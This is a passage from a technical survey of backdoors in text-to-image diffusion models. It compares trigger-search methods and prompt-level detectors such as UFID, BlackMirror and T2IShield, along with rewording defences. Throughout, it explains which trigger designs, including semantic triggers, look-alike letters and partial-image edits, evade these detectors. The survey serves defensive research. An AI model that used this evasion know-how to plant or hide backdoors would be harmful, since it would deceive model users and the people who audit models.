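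Searching over part-of-speech patterns would make more sense. Twelve parts of speech in eight positions give about 430 million patterns, but most of them aren't English, and a defender could try a sentence or two for each plausible one. None of the searches described below does this.

The trigger in SemBD, an attack by Chen and colleagues, is even harder to find by searching among words, because it is a combination of subject, action, object and scene. If the combination is a man throwing a ball to a dog on a beach, the prompt "On the shore, a dog chases the ball its owner has thrown" might set off the backdoor too.

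The reason is that cross-attention works from the text vectors c and not from the words. If a paraphrase has vectors c′ that differ from c by at most ε, then

‖Wₖc − Wₖc′‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖ · ε

and the same holds for the values. A small difference in the text vectors can make only a limited difference to the keys and values, so the denoiser reacts to the paraphrase much as it does to the original. Chen and colleagues extend this bound to the output of the whole layer. The trigger is thus a region of vectors around one meaning, and any sentence that lands inside it will do.

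A defender can't list the sentences that activate such a trigger, because there is no limit to the number of paraphrases and no rule about words that marks the edge of the region. The only way to tell whether a sentence falls inside is to run it through the model. Listing meanings instead doesn't help much, because a thousand subjects, 300 actions, a thousand objects and 100 scenes make 30 billion combinations, more than the number of token pairs. Since the backdoor is meant to stay off when part of the meaning is missing, a defender who had found the man, the ball and the dog but not the beach would learn nothing.

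A trigger that covers a region may be easier for a defender to find than a single string, because the region is a larger target and a search over vectors wouldn't need the exact wording. However, the published tests of the searches below include no trigger of this kind.

### Trying every token

The simplest search tests each token w in the vocabulary. The defender generates images from a prompt such as "a photo of w" with both the suspect model and the base model, starting from the same noise, and scores how much the two sets differ. Comparing with the base model removes false positives such as "zebra", but leaves the activation word and any ordinary words whose images the adapter has changed as a side effect.

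The search covers only single tokens, but it may also catch longer triggers. Liu and Zhang's TokenScanner does this kind of scan by calculating each token's effect from the weights instead of generating images. They found that most fragments of a trigger could set off the backdoor by themselves. If one half of "cool car" is enough, a defender has 49,408 tokens to check instead of 2.4 billion pairs. Most of a trigger's neighbours, meaning tokens with similar text vectors, could also set off the backdoor. If the trigger is "fashion", for example, "fashionable" may also work.

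This is probably the most useful published finding for anyone searching for text triggers, but it depends on the attack. SemBD's backdoor is designed not to respond to fragments of its trigger. Neighbouring tokens can also make detection harder. When Liu and Zhang tested the trigger "pass=9071" on newer generators, more than 900 neighbouring tokens had raised scores, and their detector did worse until they adjusted it to expect so many.

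### Optimising vectors and rounding them to words

Gradient descent works on the vectors that represent words, so a defender could optimise a few free vectors until the model generates the target, then replace each with the nearest real token.

The rounding can ruin the result. For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens, at positions 0, 1 and 4 on a line, and a backdoor might respond to anything above 2. The real trigger is the token at 4. The search may stop at 2.2, which activates the backdoor as a vector, but no prompt can contain it. Rounding moves it to the nearest token, at 1, which does not activate the backdoor.

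*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method usually called PEZ. At every step, PEZ rounds the vectors, measures the error of the rounded prompt and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the unrounded vectors. It maximises the CLIP similarity between the prompt and some example images, so the defender needs pictures of the target, and the search doesn't use the suspect model at all. The result is a description of the pictures, which will often steer a clean model just as well.

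UnlearnDiff, which researchers designed to test models whose developers had tried to remove a concept, does use the suspect model. It takes example images, adds noise to them and looks for the tokens t that minimise

average of ‖ε̂(zₜ, t) − ε‖²

The search looks for a prompt that helps the denoiser recover those particular images. False finds are a bigger problem here because the search can exploit anything the model can draw, whether or not the adapter taught it. Skipping the rounding makes the problem worse still. Textual Inversion, a 2022 customization method, teaches a frozen model a new object just by optimising a text vector, so finding a vector that produces the target is not evidence of a backdoor.

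Yuan and colleagues measured how often these methods err. They trained adapters on 50 celebrities, then tested each adapter for its own celebrity and for ones it had not learned. Each method searched for a prompt, then either a trained image classifier or CLIP judged the pictures. The share of false alarms below is calculated from their accuracy and recall, since the two kinds of test were equally common.

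| Method | Learned celebrities reported | Other celebrities reported by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ with classifier | 76% | 26% |
| PEZ with CLIP | 80% | 62% |
| UnlearnDiff with classifier | 92% | 76% |
| UnlearnDiff with CLIP | 98% | 96% |

UnlearnDiff with CLIP returned a positive result for almost everything it tested. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of this to judge models trained on real photographs, which perform poorly on generated images. Another likely cause is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can generate images of many celebrities without an adapter.

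### Sampling images from candidate prompts

Other searches generate images from many prompts and look for a difference between two models, so they need no pictures of the target. The closest early work on adapters is *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark*, a 2025 preprint by Sharma, Tan and colleagues. According to Liu and Zhang, it finds the words that call up what an adapter has learned by sampling images repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. They add that it was designed to find hidden concepts rather than backdoors.

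Three of its authors went on to work with Yupeng Qiu on a cheaper search called SCOPE. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, look for the prompt p that maximises

α · coherence(p) + β · distinctiveness(p) + γ · alignment(p)

Coherence means that the images from one prompt resemble each other, and distinctiveness means that they differ from the base model's images. Alignment measures how strongly the adapter's weights respond to the prompt's text vectors. It requires no images, which is why the method needs little compute.

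To calculate alignment, SCOPE breaks the adapter's correction BA into directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a strength σ. For a text vector h, the size of the adapter's response satisfies

‖BAh‖² = σ₁²(v₁ · h)² + σ₂²(v₂ · h)² + ...

Suppose a layer has two directions, with strengths 3 and 1. A vector that lies 0.8 along the first and 0.6 along the second gives 9 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.36 = 6.12. A vector at right angles to both gives 0, so the adapter has no effect on it at that layer. SCOPE keeps the two strongest directions at each layer and favours words that line up with both.

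The first stage builds words from up to three pieces. It keeps the 30 best opening pieces for each of three parts of the model and tries every ending, so it examines at most about 4.4 million two-piece combinations instead of 2.4 billion. It also adds common two-word phrases from a public collection of prompts to the candidates. An evolutionary search then combines the candidates into prompts, keeps those with the best alignment, and repeats this for 100 generations.

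In the second stage, both models generate five images for each prompt on the shortlist. SCOPE discards a prompt if the adapter's images are less similar to one another than the base model's are. It ranks the remaining prompts by how much the adapter's images differ from the base model's and how similar they are to the images from the other remaining prompts.

Qiu and colleagues collected 164 adapters for celebrities, invented people, anime characters and art styles. They measured error as the cosine distance between images from the recovered prompt and reference images of the true subject, and counted 0.3 or less as a match. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with readable activation words, their method's average distance was 0.114. PEZ reached 0.183 with the help of example images. VisDiff, which describes how two sets of images differ, reached 0.383, and CompCon, which looks for prompts that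 expose differences between two models, reached 0.475.

The last two results show how a search based only on differences typically goes wrong. Training an adapter on one person's photographs may change other things too, and the largest change isn't necessarily the subject. The weights were a much more reliable guide. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the weight-guided search with random sampling, the distance rose to 0.393, but leaving out the whole image stage raised it only to 0.130.

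SCOPE did worse when the activation word was a meaningless string of letters and digits. Across matched pairs of adapters, the average distance rose from 0.129 to 0.252. For invented people on SDXL it rose to 0.358, which is too large to count as a match. PoisonLoRA's password-like keys are similar strings.

The bigger problem for finding backdoors, however, is SCOPE's objective. SCOPE looks for the main thing an adapter has learned, which in a backdoored adapter may well be the harmless fox or art style shown on the download page. If one shortlisted prompt hit the trigger and produced a brand logo while all the others produced the fox, the ranking by agreement would place the logo low as an outlier. That ranking improved the results more than any other part of the image stage, so removing it would probably make them worse. SCOPE also tries only unaccented English text, which rules out all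 six look-alike letters above. Qiu and colleagues warn that a failed search is not evidence that an adapter is benign.

### Checking for a known concept

Yuan and colleagues avoid searching for words at all. Their method, PAIA, answers a narrower question: can this adapter draw a particular person or character? The defender supplies about ten pictures of the concept, and PAIA adds noise to them and compares how well the two models predict that noise:

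error gap = ‖ε̂(adapter) − ε‖² − ‖ε̂(base) − ε‖²

An adapter that has learned the concept should improve on the base model's noise prediction more for pictures of the concept than for unrelated pictures. PAIA therefore also measures the gap between the two models' errors on a hundred or more unrelated pictures, then uses an outlier detector to check whether the gap for the concept's pictures is unusual.

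Since the defender doesn't know the right prompt, PAIA has to limit the prompt's influence. Yuan and colleagues found that this influence is strongest in the early, noisiest steps. In the first half of the process, they therefore restore the base model's cross-attention weights and keep the adapter's other changes. In the second half, they use the full adapter, with an automatic caption as the prompt.

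PAIA detected 94% of the learned concepts in the celebrity adapters, with about 10% false alarms. Its accuracy on 690 popular adapters from Civitai ranged from 92.7% for film subjects to 96.9% for cartoons, and many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film. Qiu and colleagues got a similar figure, 95.1%, in their own test. They also got 94.1% for PEZ, far above the 59% to 75% that Yuan and colleagues got, which suggests that PEZ's score depends heavily on how one judges its images.

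PAIA also worked when the trigger was a word unrelated to the concept, with 94% accuracy for celebrities and 92% for cartoon characters. Yuan and colleagues call this a simple backdoor-style test. It shows that knowing the target can be enough to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, at least when the adapter has learned something new. But an adapter that makes the prompt "cool car" produce a plane teaches the base model nothing about planes, so there is no obvious reason for the error gap on pictures of planes to change. A backdoor that only links a phrase to something the base model can already draw could pass this check.

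The other difficulty is that PAIA needs a list of concepts to check. Once it has processed the unrelated pictures, each further concept takes about 54 seconds, so checking one adapter for 1,000 known people or characters would take 15 hours. This may suit a company looking for its own cartoon character, but it doesn't help much against an attacker whose target could be any picture.

### From open problem to first searches

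The methods differ most in what the defender has to have before starting.

| Method | What the defender needs | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, with images | Suspect model and base model | Words that change the pictures |
| PEZ | Pictures of the target | A prompt that describes them |
| UnlearnDiff | Pictures of the target, the suspect model's weights and an image classifier | A prompt that produces them |
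| VisDiff and CompCon | Images from both models | A description of the difference, or prompts that expose it |
| SCOPE | Adapter weights and base model | A prompt for the adapter's main subject |
| PAIA | Pictures of the target, adapter weights and base model | A yes or no for that concept |

A year after the survey by Truong and colleagues, text trigger inversion was still largely an open problem. Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that robust detection of triggers in prompts was still a challenge, and they left deliberate concealment to future work. The removal method in *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) starts from a known trigger phrase, but it was still quite effective when only part of the phrase was available. A search that recovers "cool" but not "car" may therefore give a defender enough to repair the model.

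Liu and Zhang wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier method designed to find triggers in text-to-image adapters without a triggered prompt. TokenScanner fills part of that gap. Its model-level tests covered words, short phrases, look-alike letters and password-like strings, but not triggers defined by a sentence pattern or a meaning.

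## Changing the prompt and checking whether the images stay the same

A company that runs an image generator for other people only has to decide whether each prompt contains a trigger. It doesn't have to search for triggers, because its users supply the prompts. One way to decide is to change the rest of the prompt and generate more images. If a trigger makes the model draw a fixed picture, that picture will keep appearing, whereas the images from an ordinary prompt should change with the words.

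With a VillanDiffusion model whose trigger is "mignneko", adding "Iron Man" to the prompt "a dog on a beach" will probably put Iron Man in the scene. Adding it to "a dog on a beach mignneko" should change almost nothing, because the model draws the attacker's picture either way.

### How UFID scores a prompt

*UFID* turns this idea into a score. For a model without prompts, it makes several copies of the starting noise, adds a little noise to each (with a weight of 0.01) and generates an image from every copy. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so for a model with prompts it instead appends random phrases to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", from a pool of very different phrases. It uses four variations by default.

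A CLIP image encoder then turns each image into a vector, and UFID calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. The method treats the images as points in a graph, with a line between each pair weighted by their similarity. Its score is the density of this graph. For M images,

density = sum of the similarities of all pairs / (M × (M − 1))

Four images make six pairs, but M × (M − 1) is 12, so this formula gives half the average similarity.

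To set the threshold, UFID generates images from 20 prompts known to be clean, calculates each image's average similarity to the other 19, and takes the largest average. Since the threshold is an ordinary average, the example below uses ordinary averages for the scores too.

| Pair of images | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
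| 1 and 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.945 |

With a threshold of 0.88, UFID would flag the prompt with the trigger and pass the ordinary one. The individual similarities are made up, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, measured almost the same averages for VillanDiffusion. Even the ordinary images have a similarity above 0.8, so the detector has to separate the two kinds of prompt within a narrow range.

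The threshold rule can cause false alarms. Four variations on "a dog on a beach" all mention a dog and a beach, while the 20 clean prompts may have nothing in common, so an ordinary prompt's images can be more alike than the images that set the threshold. The risk should be smaller if all the prompts describe similar things, such as faces.

*UFID* also gives a mathematical argument that triggered images vary less than clean ones after a small change to the input. But the proof already assumes that clean images vary more by a certain margin, and it covers added noise rather than added words, so experiments are needed to show how well the method works on prompts.

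### What happened when other teams tested it

On models without prompts, UFID had an AUC between 96% and 100% against BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, using small photographs and faces. TERD made no mistakes in the same comparison, but it needs the model's weights.

*UFID* tested prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using two collections of captions, one for celebrity faces and one for Pokémon. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) later compared UFID with its own detector, NaviT2I, which measures activity inside the denoiser. This comparison used the same model with captions of everyday scenes, and 1,000 prompts for each attack, half of them with triggers.

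| Attack | AUC in UFID's main tests (faces, Pokémon) | AUC in tests by Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 96%, 94% | 99.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Not tested | 95.7% |
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | 90%, 91% | 72.9% |
| Rickrolling, attribute version | 87%, 87% | 69.1% |
| Personalization attack | 82%, 81% | 64.0% |
| BadT2I patch, "I like this photo." | Not tested | 62.4% |
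| BadT2I patch, zero-width space | Not tested | 47.6% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | Not tested | 42.7% |

Both teams found that UFID detects VillanDiffusion well, which makes sense because VillanDiffusion produces one fixed picture. The whole-prompt version of Rickrolling instead replaces the user's description with the attacker's. Different starting noise can still produce different pictures of that description, so the images may not be near-copies.

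Even in UFID's own tests, false alarms were frequent enough to annoy users. The precision and recall (true positive rate) on face captions imply that UFID stopped about 8% of clean prompts in the VillanDiffusion test and 23% in the personalization test.

The image encoder also mattered. On Pokémon pictures, AUC was 84% to 97% with CLIP encoders or with DINO v2, another general-purpose image encoder, but only 64% to 68% with encoders trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These results suggest that a defender should test the encoder on the kind of images the generator produces, although *UFID* concludes that the method works well with different encoders.

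### When the trigger changes only part of the picture

Zhai and colleagues blame UFID's failures on its assumption of what they call "trigger dominance", that the trigger decides the output no matter what else is in the input. This is reasonable for an image classifier, which returns only a label, but an attacker targeting an image generator may want to change just one part of the picture. If the trigger turns a dog into a cat, adding "Iron Man" to the prompt can still add Iron Man to the picture, so the images will vary with the prompt as usual.

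They checked this inside the model by masking an ordinary word in prompts that contained a trigger. The denoiser's activity barely changed for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, so the trigger was dominant in those attacks, but it did change for BadT2I and EvilEdit.

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), which introduced BadT2I, shows the same thing in its images. Its patch backdoor puts a small picture in a fixed position and doesn't change the content of other regions. The trigger's cross-attention is mostly on the part of the image that the backdoor changes, which for a style backdoor is the whole image.

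Li and colleagues found that UFID has only a small difference in image similarity to detect in these cases. In the BadT2I test, clean prompts gave an average similarity of 0.748. With the trigger, similarity was 0.757 for an object swap, 0.764 for a change of style and 0.767 for a patch. The gap was at most 0.02, compared with 0.13 for VillanDiffusion.

Triggers based on meaning are also difficult to detect. Chen and colleagues tested four input-level detectors, including UFID, against SemBD on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 39.5% to 57.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

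*UFID* acknowledges that its score barely separates clean prompts from triggered ones for BadT2I. It suggests adding a second score that rises when CLIP finds a poor match between the prompt and the image. If the prompt asks for a motorbike and the model draws a bicycle, the match should be worse. With this addition, AUC was 94% for object swaps, 90% for patches and 86% for styles, on 100 prompts written by ChatGPT for each type.

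The result for patches is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' findings. In their tests, the average match between prompt and image was 0.3206 for clean prompts and 0.3203 for prompts that triggered a patch. For an object swap it was 0.3046, a slightly larger gap. The two teams used different prompts and may have used different patches, so the second score might help in some cases, but a defender shouldn't rely on it.

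The opposite mistake is also possible, because an ordinary prompt can produce very similar images. A request for a famous painting or a plain stop sign leaves the model little freedom, so adding two words may not change much. When Li and colleagues tested UFID against eight attacks, it flagged between 38% and 68% of the clean prompts in seven of the tests. It flagged none in the VillanDiffusion test, but 66% when they repeated that test with other trigger and target settings. The images from clean prompts are unlikely to have become that much more similar, so the threshold is probably unreliable.

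### How BlackMirror checks for a lasting mismatch

Li and colleagues designed BlackMirror to detect a change to part of an image. It compares the image's contents with the prompt, then checks whether any mismatch persists when the prompt changes.

In the first stage, a language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the image five times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three of the five lists. The language model also matches different names for the same thing, so a "puppy" in the prompt can count as a "dog" in the image.

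Suppose the prompt is "a dog sits beside a tree", with an invisible trigger at the start, and the image shows a cat, a tree and a fence. The tree is in both the prompt and the image, so BlackMirror treats it as safe. The cat and the fence are unexpected, and the dog is missing.

A mismatch like this is very weak evidence, since image generators often add or forget things. In the second stage, BlackMirror therefore deletes some of the safe objects from the prompt and generates five new images. Here, it would delete the tree and keep the dog and the trigger. For each image, it asks the vision-language model whether the suspicious object is present and calculates

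s = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the model's internal scores for answering "yes" and "no". The result is a confidence between 0 and 1. The stability of an unexpected object is the average of s over the new images, and for a missing object it is the average of 1 − s. BlackMirror flags the prompt if any object's stability exceeds 0.999.

| Object | Confidence that it is present in images 1 to 5 | Stability |
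|---|---|---|
| Cat (unexpected) | 0.9995, 0.9998, 0.9999, 0.9996, 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| Fence (unexpected) | 0.98, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.21 |

The fence appears in only one image, but the cat is in every image, so BlackMirror flags the prompt. The threshold is so strict that if the confidence for the cat were 1 in four images and 0.99 in the fifth, the average of 0.998 would be too low for the cat to count.

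BlackMirror runs two more checks on the same images, one for regions that look pasted in and one for artistic style. For both, it looks for a "yes" that persists instead of using the 0.999 threshold. It flags a prompt if any of the three checks finds a persistent mismatch.

### How well BlackMirror works

Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror and UFID on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with triggers in about half the prompts.

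| Attack and target | UFID: triggers caught | UFID: false alarms | BlackMirror: triggers caught | BlackMirror: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 76% | 52% | 90% | 14% |
| EvilEdit, cat to zebra | 67% | 38% | 86% | 10% |
| Personalization attack, dog to cat | 74% | 52% | 96% | 0% |
| Rickrolling, dog to cat | 100% | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 83% | 0% | 100% | 28% |
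| BadT2I, patch | 84% | 60% | 96% | 16% |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 65% | 68% | 100% | 20% |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 88% | 60% | 96% | 28% |
| Average | 80% | 49% | 95% | 15% |

BlackMirror was much better overall, although UFID had no false alarms on the fixed picture. The paper's text gives BlackMirror's false alarm rate on object swaps as below 5%, but its results table lists rates as high as 14%. The exact percentages are consistent with tests of about 50 prompts per attack (for example, 14.29% is 4 out of 28), so one prompt can change a figure by about four percentage points.

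The second stage prevents most false alarms. Without it, BlackMirror flagged every clean prompt in seven of the eight tests. Asking the vision-language model directly to find backdoors also did much worse. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of triggers caught, was 69%, compared with 89% for BlackMirror.

Li and colleagues chose the 0.999 threshold after comparing five values, apparently on the same attacks they report. This could make the results look better than they would be on new attacks. It is less of a concern because BlackMirror's averages were similar in a further test with other targets, where it caught 90% of triggers with 11% false alarms.

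BlackMirror did poorly in one case in that test, however, catching only 52% of the triggers when BadT2I turned motorbikes into bikes. This is probably because people often call a motorbike a bike, so the language model may not detect a mismatch.

A more serious limitation is that the style check covers only six styles: oil painting, watercolor, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art. The vision-language model has to choose from these or answer "none". All the style targets in the experiments (black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting) are on that list. A backdoor that produces some other style could easily go unnoticed, so these results don't show that BlackMirror can detect an arbitrary style.

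BlackMirror also assumes that objects drawn correctly have nothing to do with the trigger. This holds when a backdoor turns a dog into a cat, but it may not hold for PoisonLoRA, where the trigger word "sportswear" makes the model add a brand's logo. The model still draws the sportswear as requested, so BlackMirror could treat the word as safe and delete it from the prompt. The logo would then disappear too, and BlackMirror would mistake it for a random error.

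### Do similar words set off the backdoor?

UFID and BlackMirror try to keep the trigger while changing other words. Rewording defences instead try to break the trigger so that the user gets the picture they asked for. Their success depends on whether similar words also set off the backdoor, and the published evidence on this seems to conflict.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found that small changes were often enough. Their software replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and then adds, deletes or swaps a few characters. For example, "beautiful car" might become "beautful car". They tested two triggers for each of three attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

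| Attack | Success without rewording | Success with rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Personalization attack using Textual Inversion | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99%, 100% | 28%, 30% |

They explain the results for Rickrolling and Textual Inversion by looking at the text vectors. Before the attack, the trigger "beautiful car" is close to phrases such as "beautiful automobile". The attack moves the trigger towards the target, a chow chow, but does not move the similar phrases with it, so they still produce cars.

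A year later, largely the same team reported the opposite for some attacks in *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025). An EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "beautiful cat" still produced a zebra when the prompt used "pretty neko" instead. With another EvilEdit trigger, "mb pen", the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time after synonym replacement or a simple paraphrase. The 2024 method reduced its success rate only to 63% as judged by CLIP, or 32% as judged by GPT-4o. "Mb pen" isn't an ideal test, because "mb" has no obvious synonym and may have remained after some of the rewording. The zebra example doesn't have this problem, since both trigger words were replaced.

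The results are easier to reconcile when we consider which part of the model each attack changes. Textual Inversion changes the vector of its trigger, and Rickrolling trains the text encoder to treat a particular character differently. Words similar to the trigger have their own tokens, so they can keep their old meanings. EvilEdit changes cross-attention in the denoiser but not the text vectors, so "beautiful cat" and "pretty cat" still have similar vectors, and the altered denoiser responds to them similarly.

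A prompt that shares a word with the trigger isn't necessarily similar to it. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) tested a trigger made of a new token and "dog", which produced images of a particular can. The new token followed by "can" did not produce that can. This is evidence that part of a trigger may not work on its own, but it isn't much evidence about synonyms.

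The object backdoor in BadT2I spread to new objects rather than to new trigger words. With the trigger in the prompt, it turned a puppy into a kitten, although "puppy" had never appeared in the training prompts.

PEPPER rewrites prompts more heavily to address these problems. It uses GPT-4.1 to substitute words that have a different meaning but would produce a similar picture, so "latte" might become "beige beverage", and to add some harmless details. This reduced the success rate of most attacks to almost zero. The main failure was VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger, which still worked in 81% of long prompts and all short ones, as judged by CLIP. One rewritten prompt described a "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which may still have been too close to the trigger.

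### Longer prompts can weaken the trigger

PEPPER adds details because many triggers work less well in long prompts. Chew and colleagues compared short prompts such as "a photo of beautiful cat" with ordinary captions that had the trigger added at the end. With the captions, EvilEdit's success rate fell from 100% to 2% or less, and Rickrolling's fell from 100% to 50% for one trigger and 67% for another. The trigger "latte coffee" stayed near 100%.

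This is partly because cross-attention weights add up to one. If every token gets an equal share, a trigger token gets a sixth of the attention in a six-token prompt but only a twentieth in a twenty-token prompt. Length may not be the only cause, since real shares aren't equal and the model can easily ignore a cat mentioned after a caption about something else.

This is a problem for UFID, which makes every prompt longer. If the extra phrase weakens the trigger in some of the variations, the images will no longer all look alike, and the prompt may seem clean. BlackMirror deletes words instead, which should make the trigger relatively stronger.

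In the long-prompt tests, UFID stopped "latte coffee" completely but did almost nothing against Rickrolling. The two Rickrolling triggers succeeded 50% and 67% of the time with no defence and 55% and 71% with UFID, again as scored by CLIP. Dilution might contribute, but UFID would also work poorly if the target scene varied from image to image.

### Damage near the target

*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) looked for side effects in prompts without a trigger. It studied a Rickrolling model whose trigger makes pictures black and white. When asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the model drew the cat in colour.

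They measured how far the backdoor had moved each prompt's text vector:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the clean and backdoored vectors

For the black-and-white target, average drift was 9.4 times as large for prompts about that style as for neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.2 for a blurry style and 1.5 for a dog. Images also matched the prompt less well for the black-and-white target, but the average difference for the dog was not significant. A Textual Inversion backdoor with the black-and-white target did little damage on prompts without its trigger.

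These prompts are near the target rather than the trigger, and they don't set off the backdoor. In the cat example, the model even did the opposite of what the trigger would make it do. Chen and Zhu's results therefore don't contradict the success of rewording against Rickrolling, and they don't cover attacks on the denoiser.

### Using these effects in a probe

A defender could test a prompt by rewording it and comparing the images from the two versions. For Rickrolling, replacing a look-alike letter would sharply change the image, which is a clear warning. For EvilEdit, a synonym would leave the zebra in place, so the prompt would pass the test. A bigger rewrite might catch both attacks, but it would also change the images from harmless prompts more and cause more false alarms.

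A tester is more likely to find a backdoor by accident when words similar to the trigger also set it off. For example, "pretty cat" may work as well as "beautiful cat". Liu and Zhang found that in adapters, too, most of a trigger's neighbouring tokens can set off the backdoor. Trying similar words doesn't help a tester find an attack that changes the meaning of only one token.

Damage near the target could be a warning sign, and a defender could look for it without any trigger by asking for many common styles and checking whether the model still produces them. But they would need a clean text encoder for comparison, and the dog results suggest that this test could easily miss an object target.

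### Why passing prompts do not clear a model

When a prompt lacks the trigger, a well-made backdoored model generates varied images that match the prompt, so UFID and BlackMirror have nothing to detect. *UFID* presents its method as a filter for prompts, unlike Elijah, which judges models, and notes that filtering leaves the backdoor in place.

Suppose a trigger such as "sportswear" appears in one of every 5,000 ordinary prompts. If a defender checks 1,000 random prompts, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains it. The defender would need to check about 15,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

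A defender who checked 15,000 prompts with BlackMirror would expect only three to contain the trigger, but the method's average false alarm rate of 15% would produce about 2,250 false alarms. A clean model would produce about as many flags, so counting them wouldn't show whether the model had a backdoor.

The content of the flags would be more useful. BlackMirror reports which object, patch or style didn't match, so a defender could look for a mismatch that keeps appearing with the same word. If three prompts about sportswear all produced the same unrequested logo, the defender could try "sportswear" in new prompts and compare the images with the base model's. But this only works if the tested prompts included the trigger, or something close enough to activate it.

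## Reading the model's internal response to each word

UFID and BlackMirror evaluate a prompt by its finished images. A defender who has the model's weights can also look inside the denoiser while it generates the image. This should help most with small targets. A patch in one corner barely changes how similar the images are, but the trigger must still change something inside the model for the patch to appear.

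Researchers have looked for that change in the attention maps of the words, the activity of the denoiser's layers, the keys and values of object words, and the path from noise to picture. These detectors all check a supplied prompt, so they can't detect a trigger that the prompt doesn't contain.

### Attention maps that grow alike

A token's attention map is a small picture made from the cross-attention weights that the token receives from all the regions of the half-finished image. For the prompt "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" is bright where the dog is taking shape.

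In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that some triggers make the maps of all the words look alike, which they call assimilation. They argue this happens because a trigger has to suppress the other words, which would otherwise pull the image away from the attacker's picture and towards their own meanings.

T2IShield has two tests for this similarity, and both start by averaging each token's map over 50 denoising steps. The simpler test, FTT, measures how far the maps are from their common average:

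F = average over tokens of ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here Mᵢ is the map of token i and M̄ is the average map. FTT flags the prompt if F is below 2.5.

Suppose an image has two regions. If the map for "dog" is (0.8, 0.2) and the map for "beach" is (0.2, 0.8), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and each map is 0.42 away from it. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), each is only 0.07 from their new average of (0.55, 0.45). Real maps have many more regions, so their scores are larger.

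The other test, CDA, keeps more detail. It reduces each map to 20 numbers and calculates how these numbers vary together across the tokens. A linear classifier, trained on labelled examples, then uses this pattern to classify the prompt as clean or triggered.

| Test | Attack | Triggered prompts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 98% | 93% |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 96% | 66% |
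| CDA | Rickrolling | 86% | 97% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 95% | 80% |

The test data had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so the VillanDiffusion results imply that FTT stopped about half of the clean prompts and CDA almost a quarter. Wang and colleagues used 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts to set up the tests. The final evaluation used new triggers and targets but the same two attacks, so the results are little evidence of how either test would handle a new kind of attack.

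T2IShield also searches a flagged prompt for the trigger. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from one half and compares the result with the image from the full prompt. If the two images are similar enough, it keeps that half. Otherwise, it tries the other half. It repeats this until one token is left, which takes three rounds for an eight-token prompt. If neither half reproduces the image, T2IShield treats the prompt as a false alarm.

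The search had an F1 score of 86% on the same two attacks, but *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues) later measured 9% for the personalization attack and 0% for EvilEdit. The search can't return "beautiful cat" if it stops at a single token. When the trigger changes only the cat, half of a prompt also still produces a different scene, so the search may reject a real trigger as a false alarm.

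### Attention that changes too slowly

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by the four researchers behind T2IShield, also analyzes attention maps but measures how quickly they change. It focuses on the end token, which the tokenizer adds to every prompt and whose vector acts as a summary of the whole prompt.

With a clean prompt, attention moves from this summary to the individual words as the picture takes shape, so the end token's map changes faster than the average map. The researchers found that it tends to change more slowly when the prompt contains a trigger. The simpler version of their detector, DAA-I, calculates

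score = sum over a few early steps of [d(end token) − average d of the other tokens]

where d is the distance between a token's map at one step and its map at the next. A low score is suspicious.

For example, suppose the end token's map changes by 0.012, 0.010 and 0.009 over three steps, while the other maps change by an average of 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008. The score is 0.004, which is above the threshold of 0.00048, so the prompt passes. If the end token's changes were 0.007, 0.008 and 0.008 instead, the score would be −0.004 and the prompt would fail.

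DAA-I treats each map separately. DAA-S, the more elaborate version, treats the tokens as a network in which tokens with similar maps have stronger links. It models the state x of the network with the equation

dx/dt = Fx + cAx

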